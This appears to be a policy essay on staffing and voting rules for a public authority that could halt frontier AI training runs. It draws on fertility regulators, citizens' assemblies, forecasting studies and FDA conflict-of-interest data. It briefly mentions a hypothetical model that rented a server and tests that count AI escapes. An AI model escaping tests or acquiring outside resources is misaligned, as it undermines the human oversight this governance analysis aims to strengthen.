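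The difficulty is choosing the groups. Unions and large charities have staff who can attend meetings, while people in temporary jobs usually have nobody to send. A patients' group might take money from a company that wants the model finished.

Random selection avoids that choice. Randomly chosen members also have advantages over politicians. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, argued on the podcast Denizen that they have no re-election to worry about and no campaign to pay for, so lobbyists have less to offer them. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* makes a similar case for randomly chosen juries to oversee AGI.

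But a randomly selected group must be large to represent the public reliably. Suppose 60 per cent of the public would want a strict limit on danger. A single citizen chosen at random would disagree with that majority 40 per cent of the time. In a randomly chosen assembly of 40, opponents of a strict limit would outnumber supporters only about 7 per cent of the time. One or two citizens on a board of seven could ask useful questions, but they would be too few to represent the public.

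### A fertility regulator with a lay majority

Britain has long given people from outside the field a majority on its fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The HFEA, set up by the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos, so its power resembles that of a pause authority that licenses training runs.

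The HFEA's chair and deputy chair must never have been registered doctors, worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or helped to commission or fund research on them. People with these backgrounds must make up at least a third but less than half of the other members. With a chair, a deputy chair and 12 other members, the authority would have four or five professionals and nine or ten laypeople.

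A government minister appoints every member, so the lay members are not a random sample. The membership rule does not require an ethicist, but the minister must consider whether the views of both men and women will inform the authority's work. This gives the people whom fertility treatment affects limited representation.

Montgomery's *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism* called the new Act the first attempt in English law at a comprehensive framework for making medical science democratically accountable. He expected lawmakers to copy the licensing authority if it succeeded. Parliament later adopted a similar rule for the Human Tissue Authority, where at least half the members must never have had a professional interest in the activities it regulates.

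A technical regulator can evidently work under lay control. It is much harder to tell how lay members have changed the HFEA's decisions, because Britain has no fertility regulator run by doctors to compare it with. The full authority also delegates some licensing work. HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) include an instrument for delegating it and rules for meetings of a Licence Committee and an Executive Licensing Panel. If a pause authority copied the HFEA's membership rule for its main board but left decisions about halts to a panel of specialists, the board's lay majority would have little influence over those decisions.

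Copying the rule would ease the shortage of experts. A board of 14 would need only four or five people who had worked in AI, and even strict exclusion rules left about eight willing candidates in the hypothetical pool. The ban on chairs who have worked in the field would be stricter than any cooling-off period, since someone who had left a laboratory 20 years ago still could not lead the authority.

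### Non-scientists on the DNA committee

The United States tried a weaker version of lay membership in the 1970s. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974. According to NIH's *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, the agency was responding to public concern about the safety of new techniques for manipulating genetic material.

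Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, later ordered the committee to add several non-scientists. One of them, Ray Thornton, became its chairman. Some scientists objected, including Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of this research. They feared that laymen would not understand the complex science, according to the National Library of Medicine.

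The committee kept working after the change, so the new members did not make it unworkable, but that is only weak evidence that they improved its advice. It also only advised NIH, so the agency's scientists had a chance to catch a layman's mistake before a final decision. Berg's objection would be stronger against a board whose vote could immediately stop a training run.

### Citizens' assemblies on AI

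In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen people hear evidence on a public question, discuss it and make recommendations. DemNext counts more than 1,000 such processes worldwide, and several recent ones have dealt with AI.

One of the best documented citizens' assemblies on AI took place in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 volunteered to attend for four days. The organisers then drew 40 of the volunteers at random, weighting the draw so that the group would match the population more closely in age, sex, education and politics.

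Only about 2.5 per cent of the people invited volunteered. About 49 per cent of the volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44 per cent of those who answered the questionnaire, and fewer placed themselves on the political right. The final group had a smaller share of graduates, at 37.5 per cent, but weighting cannot correct for traits left out of the draw, such as an unusually strong interest in AI.

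On the first weekend, members heard from experts and two national politicians and chose which issues to discuss. On the second, they cut eight groups of issues to five, then wrote 20 proposals, settling some disagreements by vote. They wanted a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own. None of the proposals dealt with halting frontier development, and the members had no power to enact any of them.

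Other assemblies have considered more everyday uses of AI. In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, 78 residents met on eight days between April and June 2026 to discuss how AI could help older people live independently. They recommended a chatbot for questions about long-term care, local staff to support it, and more robots in nursing homes, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*. The state parliament would debate the proposals and pass them to a committee. In Snohomish County, Washington, 29 residents spent about 40 hours on recommendations for the county's own use of AI, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*.

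Deciding what chance of a disaster is acceptable is a less familiar task than choosing a care chatbot. A forum on AI agents described by Stanford FSI came a little closer to that task. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them in medicine or finance, but would consider riskier uses with safeguards such as privacy protection or user control. This suggests that ordinary people can say on what conditions they would accept a risk, though a bad financial decision is much less serious than a disaster that shuts down hospitals.

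Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 80 per cent of US adults supported federal authority to block a risky AI system. Only 9 per cent thought that rules drafted by the industry would be designed mainly to protect the public. But support for this federal authority doesn't show that people want randomly chosen citizens to exercise it.

### California's four advisers

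California's governor, Gavin Newsom, chose a small group of prominent people instead of an assembly. His order of 18 September 2026 called for experts to recommend, within two months, how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. One idea under consideration was a "kill switch" that companies would have to develop for frontier models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026).

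Newsom named the four advisers five days later (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). Jason Goldman, the former product leader, was also the White House's first chief digital officer. Gillian Hadfield, the alignment professor, also works on how to design laws and regulators for AI. Alondra Nelson, the former science office head, now leads a research group on technology and social values. Rob Reich of Stanford studies how to govern new science.

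The advisers could suggest changes to the law but could not pass a law or order a shutdown. They also did not control the final report. According to the Governor of California, the state's Government Operations Agency developed it after consulting them and the Office of Emergency Services.

The report went further than the September order by proposing the state's own shutdown power and the cap on recursive self-improvement. The advisers may have pressed for these additions, but the agency or the emergency office could equally have done so.

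As a group, the four are closer to ethicists and policy scholars than to representatives of the public. None of them speaks for a union or a patients' group, and Newsom picked them for their expertise. They also had strong opinions. After the report came out, Reich joked that a frontier developer's cafeteria gets more oversight than its models, and Nelson accused Big Tech of a cavalier attitude to risk, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Advisers can reasonably speak like that, but if a voting member did so before a hearing, the laboratory could easily argue that the member had prejudged its case.

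Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. California's legislators therefore still have time to decide who would give the shutdown order and whether anyone outside the government should take part.

### Whether citizens would defer to experts

Berg worried that laypeople would not understand the science. Another worry is that they would simply repeat the opinions of the experts who teach them.

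The Swiss assembly gives some reason for concern. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, gave the introductory talk on the first day and spoke again on the second. The members later proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as one possible recipient. On average, they also viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the start.

One innocent explanation is that 57 per cent of survey respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly before the assembly met, compared with 10 per cent who trusted technology companies. Members may also have become less afraid of AI because they had learned more about it. They rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, though people tend to think a speaker who persuaded them was fair.

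A control group would help separate the effect of the assembly from other causes, such as a change in the news. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberation on AI rules that compared 202 people from across the United States with a control group of 273, and 52 people from Colorado with a control group of 67. But a control group cannot show whether good information or a biased speaker changed people's minds. To find out, organisers could run two assemblies on the same question with different experts.

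The choice of experts could matter a great deal. In Field's survey, safety researchers were much more worried about catastrophic risks than academics were, so an assembly that heard only from safety researchers would get a very different account from one that heard only from academics.

Assembly members should probably defer to a biologist who tells them that a model's instructions for making a virus would fail, but they should be warier of adopting the biologist's opinion about how much risk a country should take. Organisers could ask experts to present their estimates without recommending a limit, and ask members to write down their preferred limits before and after the discussion. Large shifts towards one speaker's known view would then be easy to spot.

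### Setting the limit before the emergency

Citizens' assemblies are too slow to decide whether to halt a training run. The Swiss members met over 16 days and the German ones over about ten weeks, while the authority in the invented case has three days. DemNext, which promotes assemblies, calls them slow, resource-intensive and hard to scale.

A permanent assembly would be quicker, because its members would already know the subject. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* points out that randomly chosen panels can reconvene quickly, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a proposal for a permanent assembly on AI in the UK. But lobbyists would have time to find a permanent assembly's members, and members who served for years might come to think like the experts who brief them. Members would also need access to secret or dangerous information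 to judge an emergency properly.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposed consulting the public at three speeds. AI systems would first ask huge numbers of people what they want from the technology, which could produce a draft set of principles within months. People would then discuss the draft online, and citizens' assemblies would eventually revise or replace it. The first stage would rely on the platforms of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, so these companies would be collecting views that might later be used to restrict them. Landemore acknowledged this conflict and saw the later stages as a partial remedy. Her plan could produce broad principles, but even its fastest stage would take far longer than three days.

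It is more practical to ask the public before the emergency. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) thought assemblies were well suited to deciding how much risk a society should bear and to reviewing, after an incident, whether institutions had acted properly. Experts would investigate a technical incident, and officials would respond within limits that an assembly had helped to set. The table applies this division to the invented case, with made-up limits.

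| Task | Who does it, and when | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Decide how much danger is acceptable | Citizens, months before | At most a 1 in 500 chance of disaster per model |
| Set bounds on emergency action | Citizens, months before | Officials may stop training, but must publish their reasons within 30 days |
| Work out how dangerous the model is | Experts, within three days | One team says 1 in 1,000, the other 1 in 50 |
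| Choose a response within the bounds | Officials, within three days | Stop or continue |
| Review what everyone did | Citizens, afterwards | A public report |

The two teams' estimates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50, so the assembly's limit, like any other between those figures, does not settle whether training should stop. The assembly would also have to decide what happens when experts disagree. This run would stop if it took only one qualified team to put the danger above the limit, but would continue if both teams had to agree. Citizens could choose between these rules without reading the logs, since the choice depends only on how cautious they want to be.

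Developers now make many of these choices. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that they mostly use capability thresholds, meaning levels of performance that trigger extra safety measures, and cites proposals to take advice from the public or from panels drawn from several groups. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer zero on consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, between 51 and 78 per cent of surveyed experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. A third party could be a government agency, though, so this finding does not directly support a citizens' assembly.

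Engineers would still have to turn the public's limit on risk into tests. If citizens accepted a 1 in 500 chance of disaster, for example, engineers would have to decide how many escapes in 200 trials that allows. How cautious the engineers are could affect their answer, so the assembly should be able to question them about it before the test is used.

The wording of the question matters too. Suppose the limit were a 1 in 500 chance of disaster per model, and five laboratories each trained two models a year at that limit. The chance of at least one disaster in ten years would be about 18 per cent, assuming the risks were independent. Someone who was comfortable with "1 in 500 per model" might be horrified by "nearly 1 in 5 per decade". To keep the risk over the decade to 1 in 100, the limit for each model would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

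Developers can also make a risk look smaller by choosing what to compare it with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that many developers increasingly measure marginal risk, the difference from some baseline, and that their baselines differ. If a rival has already released a similar model, a new one may add almost no marginal risk. Ten such releases could each pass while the total risk kept growing. An assembly would therefore need to see both total and marginal risk, and someone other than the developers should write the question it considers.

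## How the mix of members and the voting rule affect the decision

Suppose a citizens' assembly has set the limit at a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, and a board of five must apply it to the training run in the invented case. The members estimate the chance at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 500, 1 in 200, 1 in 90 and 1 in 50. Two of them put it above the limit, so the run stops if a halt requires two votes and continues if it requires three.

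The voting rule determines which of the ranked estimates the board acts on. If a halt needs three of five votes, the board acts on the middle estimate, here 1 in 200. If it needs two, the board acts on the second highest, 1 in 90. Changing a member can have the same effect as changing the rule. If someone more worried replaced the member who said 1 in 200, this run would also stop under majority voting. It therefore makes little sense to argue about either the seats or the voting rule without knowing the other.

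### How estimates differ between groups

The best-known comparison of risk estimates is now several years old. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Some participants were experts on those threats. Others were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported these median estimates from about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters:

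| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI reduces the human population to below 5,000 | 3% | 0.38% |

If the limit were a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe this century, a typical expert would want to halt development and a typical superforecaster would not. On a board with two such experts and three such superforecasters, whether development stopped would depend on the voting rule.

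Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that discussion did little to close the gap over four months, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together a worried group, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and a sceptical group, who put it at 0.12 per cent. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. A board with three days to decide should expect to vote while its members still disagree.

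The experts may not have been typical of their field. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. That figure comes from the tournament report, as quoted in the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The same discussion describes a survey in which the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. Lay members of a board should probably see every estimate in both forms.

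We can't yet tell which group's forecasts for the century were right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been resolved by 2025. People who did well on these short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about the long term than the others. An appointing body could therefore choose board members for their forecasting skill without favouring either side.

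A survey from May and June 2026 shows a different pattern. The institute asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median superforecaster gave it a 70 per cent chance, the median expert 62 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. The question differed from those in 2022, so superforecasters haven't necessarily become more worried than experts about the worst outcomes. But the result is a reason not to assume that ordinary citizens would be the most cautious members of a board. They might still vote for a halt more readily than their estimates suggest, since most Americans in Verasight's poll wanted the government to be able to block risky systems.

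The experts' answers also depended heavily on how fast they thought AI would improve. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. This difference is about as large as the gap between experts and superforecasters in 2022. Board members who seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is may therefore disagree about how fast it will improve. A board could check this by asking each member to estimate the risk under both slow and rapid progress.

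### Five members and five voting rules

A simple model shows how much the voting rule matters. Call a run dangerous if its risk is above the limit, and safe if it is below. Suppose each of five members votes to halt a dangerous run with probability 0.7 and a safe one with probability 0.2, and that their mistakes are independent. These numbers are invented. If *n* members each vote to halt with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of them do so is given by the binomial formula:

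P(at least *k* votes) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, adding up the terms from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members from *n*. For a dangerous run and a rule of three votes, the terms for three, four and five votes are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to about 0.84. The other results are:

| Votes it takes to halt | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped |
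|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 67% |
| 2 (so four members must agree to proceed) | 97% | 26% |
| 3 | 84% | 6% |
| 4 | 53% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 17% | 0.03% |

Depending on how many votes are needed to halt a run, the same five people can stop nearly every dangerous run or fewer than a fifth of them. The best rule depends on how common dangerous runs are and how bad it is to miss one. Suppose 10 runs in every 100 are dangerous. Requiring two votes instead of three would stop about 1.3 more dangerous runs and about 18 more safe ones per 100. This is worthwhile if missing a dangerous run is more than about 14 times as bad as stopping a safe one. Requiring one vote instead of two is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous run is more than about 130 times as bad.

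Missing a dangerous run does not always lead to disaster. If the run has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a disaster 2,000 times as bad as a needless halt, then missing it is about 40 times as bad as the halt. Someone who accepts these figures should want the two-vote rule, so even very cautious people can have good reason not to let a single member order a halt.

### When one member can decide

Rosenbacke and colleagues use rocket launches to explain who inside an organisation should be able to say no. Mission control asks every station for approval before a launch, and one "no-go" is enough to hold the rocket. This rule works well for rockets because a needless delay usually does little harm and each station monitors something the others do not. The same rule would stop two-thirds of safe runs on a board whose members all study the same evidence, and each halt can last for months.

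*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains the general problem. Suppose several people can each take some action alone, and each will take it only if they think it would do good. Their estimates contain random errors, so if the action is in fact harmful, one person who badly overestimates its value is enough to cause the harm. If *N* people each make that mistake independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With five people and a 0.2 chance of error, that is 67 per cent, the figure in the table.

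This can happen even if nobody is selfish or foolish. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not, and their restraint made no difference.

The unilateralist's curse is also an argument for having a pause authority. If five laboratories each decide alone whether to start a dangerous run, and each has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will start it. The most optimistic laboratory in effect decides for everyone. But if any one member of the authority could order a halt, its most pessimistic member would decide instead.

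Requiring unanimity for a halt creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken member can block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and give the vetoes of the UN Security Council's permanent members as an example. In the model, a board that needed all five votes would fail to stop 83 per cent of dangerous runs.

One remedy in the paper is for each person to ask how likely they are to be right if everyone else disagrees. Suppose again that 1 run in 10 is dangerous, and that one member votes to halt while four vote to continue. A vote to halt is 3.5 times as likely when the run is dangerous as when it is safe (0.7 against 0.2), and a vote to continue is 0.375 times as likely (0.3 against 0.8). Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 3.5 once and by 0.375 four times gives odds of danger of about 1 to 130. The lone member should conclude that the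 run is probably safe, unless they have reason to trust their judgement more than their colleagues'.

Suppose a five-member board faces a biological danger. Its only biologist would recognise 90 per cent of dangerous runs, while each of the other four members would recognise 40 per cent. A majority vote would stop only 49 per cent of those runs, far fewer than the biologist would stop alone. Listening to the biologist before voting would help, but the others might not be persuaded in time.

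A board could deal with this by letting any member impose a short hold, perhaps of three days, and requiring a majority to extend it. In the original model, at least one member would briefly hold up 67 per cent of safe runs, but only 6 per cent would stop for months. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is milder, but doesn't disappear, when people can undo the action. A laboratory could fairly complain if it had to pause for three days at every checkpoint, so the board might also limit how often a member could use the power.

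### Shared errors

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is a famous argument for majority voting. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right. In the model, a majority vote among seven members would stop 87 per cent of dangerous runs and 3 per cent of safe ones. With 15 members, it would stop 95 per cent of dangerous runs and 0.4 per cent of safe ones.

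The theorem also implies that a larger board makes worse decisions when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If each member would recognise only 40 per cent of dangerous runs, a five-member board voting by majority would stop 32 per cent of them, and a 15-member board only 21 per cent. Members could easily be this unreliable when facing a kind of danger that nobody has seen before.

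The assumption that members make independent mistakes is harder to satisfy. If all five rely on the same faulty test and always vote the same way, the board stops 70 per cent of dangerous runs and 20 per cent of safe ones under any voting rule, just as a single member would. If they rely on that test in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, a majority vote stops about 77 per cent of dangerous runs and 13 per cent of safe ones.

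The best argument for members with varied backgrounds is that they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose the five were replaced by slightly worse judges, who each vote to halt 65 per cent of dangerous runs and 25 per cent of safe ones, but whose mistakes are independent. Their majority would stop 76 per cent of dangerous runs and 10 per cent of safe ones, outperforming five better judges who always made the same mistakes. In the invented case, five evaluation specialists who learned the same methods might all accept the laboratory's claim that the test environment was faulty. A security specialist who had investigated real break-ins might ask why the model rented a server.

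Members from different professions may still make the same mistakes. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of expert predictions about AI, found no systematic differences between the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. A board with one member from each of those groups could look varied and still think alike. Field found a much larger difference between AI safety researchers and other academics. The appointing body could check for different mistakes more directly by testing candidates on old safety cases and choosing people who miss different faults.

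In the tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But combining forecasts did not help with some developments that nearly everyone thought unlikely. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent, so no mix of the two groups would have considered it likely.

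Members can also lose their independence during a meeting, when the most confident person speaks first and others adopt that person's view. They could avoid some of this by writing down their estimates before the discussion, then sharing evidence and voting. The discussion is still useful because one member may know something the others don't, such as that a test was faulty.

Rosenbacke and colleagues mention an old rule in the Talmud under which an accused person went free if every judge voted guilty, because unanimity was taken as a sign that the judges had stopped examining the case. A pause authority should not copy that rule, since all five members may agree because the danger is obvious. But its voting record could help show whether members judge independently. In the model, if 1 run in 10 is dangerous, independent members would be unanimous in about 31 per cent of cases. If a real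 board were unanimous in 90 per cent of cases, either its cases would be unusually easy or its members would be copying each other.

### What published seat lists leave out

Rosenbacke and colleagues chose five varied fields for their small body, which suits its job of judging laboratories' public answers. An investor or a public health specialist can tell whether an answer names a person and a date. The same mix would be less suited to deciding whether to halt a training run, because only one of the five seats is for AI safety research. If the other four members relied on that person to interpret the logs, their votes would add little independent judgment.

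The term sheet gives no voting rule, which matters less because the body it describes cannot stop anyone. A six-member board that could order halts would also need a rule for ties, which would decide the closest cases.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at US nuclear weapons facilities, has up to five members. As Hastings-Woodhouse described it, all are respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. The party limit protects against partisan bias, but not against mistakes common to the whole profession. The protection also depends on the voting rule. The board can only make recommendations, but if it could order halts by majority vote, three members of one party could order one alone. Requiring four votes would force them to persuade someone else.

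California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have created a Board of Frontier Models within the state's Government Operations Agency and required the board's approval before the agency's regulations took effect, according to LegiPlex. The board would have voted on general rules, which is a very different job from deciding within three days whether to stop a particular training run. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024).

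The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2027 the agency was to set a new computing threshold, but the old one would stay in force until it did. A deadlocked board could therefore have let the threshold become outdated, but the law would still have had a definition of the models it covered. The rules for a pause authority should be just as clear about whether a training run continues or stops when the board cannot reach a decision.

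### Requiring a supermajority to proceed

Hastings-Woodhouse did not say how large a supermajority her board would need at each checkpoint. On a board of five, it could mean four votes to continue a run, which would let any two members stop it, as under the two-vote rule in the table.

The rule becomes much stricter when a model has to pass several checkpoints. If a safe model faced four of them and the members judged it afresh each time, the chance of at least one needless halt would be 70 per cent, compared with 21 per cent under majority voting. In practice, members who approved a model once would probably approve it again, so the difference would be smaller. This tendency would also make later checkpoints less useful for catching a dangerous model the board had already let through.

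She also suggested letting a simple majority approve decisions that are easy to reverse, such as adopting a new test, but requiring a supermajority for those that might be irreversible, such as using a new model inside the project or resuming training after a pause. This fits the arithmetic, because requiring a supermajority leads to more needless halts, which are worth accepting only when a wrong approval would be much worse.

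A critic could reply that long halts can be irreversible too, because a company may run out of money or a foreign rival may take a permanent lead. Under a four-vote rule, two members could keep a safe AI system out of use for years without persuading a third. Defenders of the rule can answer that losing a lead is less harmful than losing a city, but the strength of that argument depends on how likely the disaster is, which is what the members disagree about. A compromise would require a new vote every few months, with new evidence from the laboratory each time. In the model, a safe run has a 74 per cent chance of getting the four votes in any one vote.

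Requiring a supermajority to approve a training run also makes each appointment matter more. Suppose two of the five members believe that nobody should train frontier models at all. If a halt takes three votes, they still have to convince one colleague, but if it takes only two, they can stop every run, whoever holds the other three seats. People who want the stricter rule should be especially careful to choose members who could be persuaded by a good safety case.

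### Vacancies and recusals

A voting rule that works for five members can fail when some resign, or withdraw because of a tie to the laboratory, and only three or four are left to vote. The table uses the same model as before and shows the share of dangerous runs stopped, then the share of safe runs stopped.

| Members taking part | Halting takes three votes | Proceeding takes four votes | Proceeding takes two-thirds of those taking part |
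|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84%, 6% | 97%, 26% | 97%, 26% |
| 4 | 65%, 3% | 99%, 59% | 92%, 18% |
| 3 | 34%, 0.8% | 100%, 100% | 78%, 10% |

When a halt takes three votes, an absent member has the same effect as a vote to continue. A laboratory could then benefit from forcing its strongest critic to withdraw, even if no ally took the seat. When proceeding takes four votes, an absence has the same effect as a vote to halt. A government could then stop development without saying so by leaving two seats empty, because the three remaining members could not approve any run, however safe.

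Setting the threshold as a share of the members who take part avoids the worst of this. If two-thirds of them must approve a run, two votes against it are enough to halt it whether five, four or three members are present. The board still becomes less likely to stop a dangerous run as attendance falls, because fewer people are there to notice the danger. A minimum attendance would prevent one or two people from deciding alone, but if all five had to attend, any member could block a decision by staying away.

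Another assumption of the model is that the missing members are no different from the rest. In a case about OpenAI, the members who withdrew might be the two who had worked there and knew how its training runs failed. A board could name substitutes in advance for each kind of expertise, so that an engineer who withdrew would be replaced by another engineer. The substitutes would need to read the evidence in ordinary cases too, because someone who first saw the logs on the morning of the vote would probably follow whoever sounded most certain.

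## Whether conflict-of-interest rules keep members impartial

Every recusal deprives a board of a vote, and often of the member's expertise. Recusal is justified if the member's tie would have affected the decision and no milder rule would have dealt with it. Some ties are much more likely than others to affect a decision, and they are not always the most obvious ones.

### The ties a member might have

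Options, which give someone the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, can tie a member more closely to a laboratory's share price than shares of the same value do. Suppose a member has options to buy 10,000 shares in a laboratory at $100 each, and the shares now trade at $110. The member could make $100,000 by using the options and selling the shares today. If a halt cut the share price by 10 per cent, to $99, that gain would disappear, while another member with $100,000 of ordinary shares would lose only $10,000. If members had to report only the value of each holding, these two would report the same amount.

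Other ties support a member's work without making the member richer. A laboratory might fund a professor's research or supply computing credits, which let researchers use its models or computers for free. A professor who owns no shares may still have students whose projects would end if the credits stopped. A member who consults for a laboratory receives a personal fee and has regular contact with the people who pay it.

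Philanthropic money is harder to trace. An early investor in a laboratory may give part of the profits to a foundation that funds AI safety research. A researcher with one of the foundation's grants has no contract with the laboratory, but a halt that cut the value of the investor's shares could shrink the next round of grants. The investor might also have given the money out of fear of AI and favour a halt, so it is hard to know in which direction the grant would bias the researcher.

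Some members will have received nothing from a laboratory but hope to work for one later. Others will have signed an open letter calling for a pause, or spent years arguing against one, and would find it embarrassing to vote the other way. Requiring these members to sell their shares would not remove the conflict, because their reputations would still be at stake.

An appointing body should not bar everyone who has taken a public position on AI, because experts who wanted a seat would then keep quiet about dangers they had found. Judges often have published views about the law, and people accept this as long as the judge has not decided a case before hearing it. The appointing body could ask candidates what evidence would change their minds, and choose members who start from different positions.

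### What each remedy does

No single rule covers all these ties:

| Remedy | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Members declare their ties, so others can judge how far to trust their votes | Ties the form does not ask about; the member still votes |
| Recusal | A member with a tie withdraws from the case | Hopes of a future job; influence on colleagues before the case began |
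| Divestment | Members sell their shares and options | Grants, friendships and reputations |
| Cooling-off period | Nobody may move between a laboratory and the authority for a set time | Job offers that can wait; jobs with a laboratory's investors or law firm, unless the rule covers them |
| Permanent ban on later jobs | Members may never work for a laboratory they have judged | Ties from before they joined; good candidates who want to return to the industry |

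Members should sell any shares in AI laboratories when they take office, because a member who sold a laboratory's shares the week before voting to halt its work would be profiting from secret information.

A cooling-off period is fairer if the authority pays former members during it, because an unpaid one would favour candidates who were already rich or close to retirement. A board of seven serving three-year terms would lose about 2.3 members a year. Paying each of them $200,000 a year for two years would cost about $930,000 a year, which is small compared with the cost of the examiners.

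The hope of a job at a laboratory could make officials strict, although people usually assume it makes them lenient. A member might try to impress laboratories by finding faults, or write rules so complicated that every laboratory needed a former member to explain them. That strictness would not necessarily make anyone safer, since a member could demand enormous amounts of paperwork and still vote against every halt. A cooling-off period would weaken both temptations, because a laboratory will pay less for knowledge of rules that are two years out of date.

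### How ties affected votes on medicines

Some of the most detailed evidence on conflicts of interest comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. The FDA asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs, though it does not always follow their advice. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) compared the votes of 1,379 committee members with the financial interests they reported. The data covered 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

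The study reported its results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of a member with ties voting for the company whose drug was under review were twice those of a member with no ties. The last column shows the chance of supporting the company that each ratio implies, assuming a member with no ties had a 50 per cent chance.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of supporting the company |
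|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| To the company and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| To the company alone | 1.49 | 60% |
| Served on advisory boards for the company alone | 4.97 | 83% |

Chance could easily explain the small difference for members who also had ties to competitors (p = 0.48). The results for the other two groups were statistically significant.

The last figure doesn't prove that advisory work changed anyone's vote, since a company may invite people to advise it because they already like its products. But those choosing members of a pause authority can still use it to judge who is likely to favour a laboratory, whether or not the laboratory's money is the reason.

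Other research found weaker effects. The consumer group Public Citizen studied 221 FDA committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, the group found only a weak relationship between some conflicts and voting, and excluding the members with those conflicts would not have changed the results. Public Citizen still recommended that people with large conflicts recuse themselves. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found mixed evidence on whether conflicts affect members' votes.

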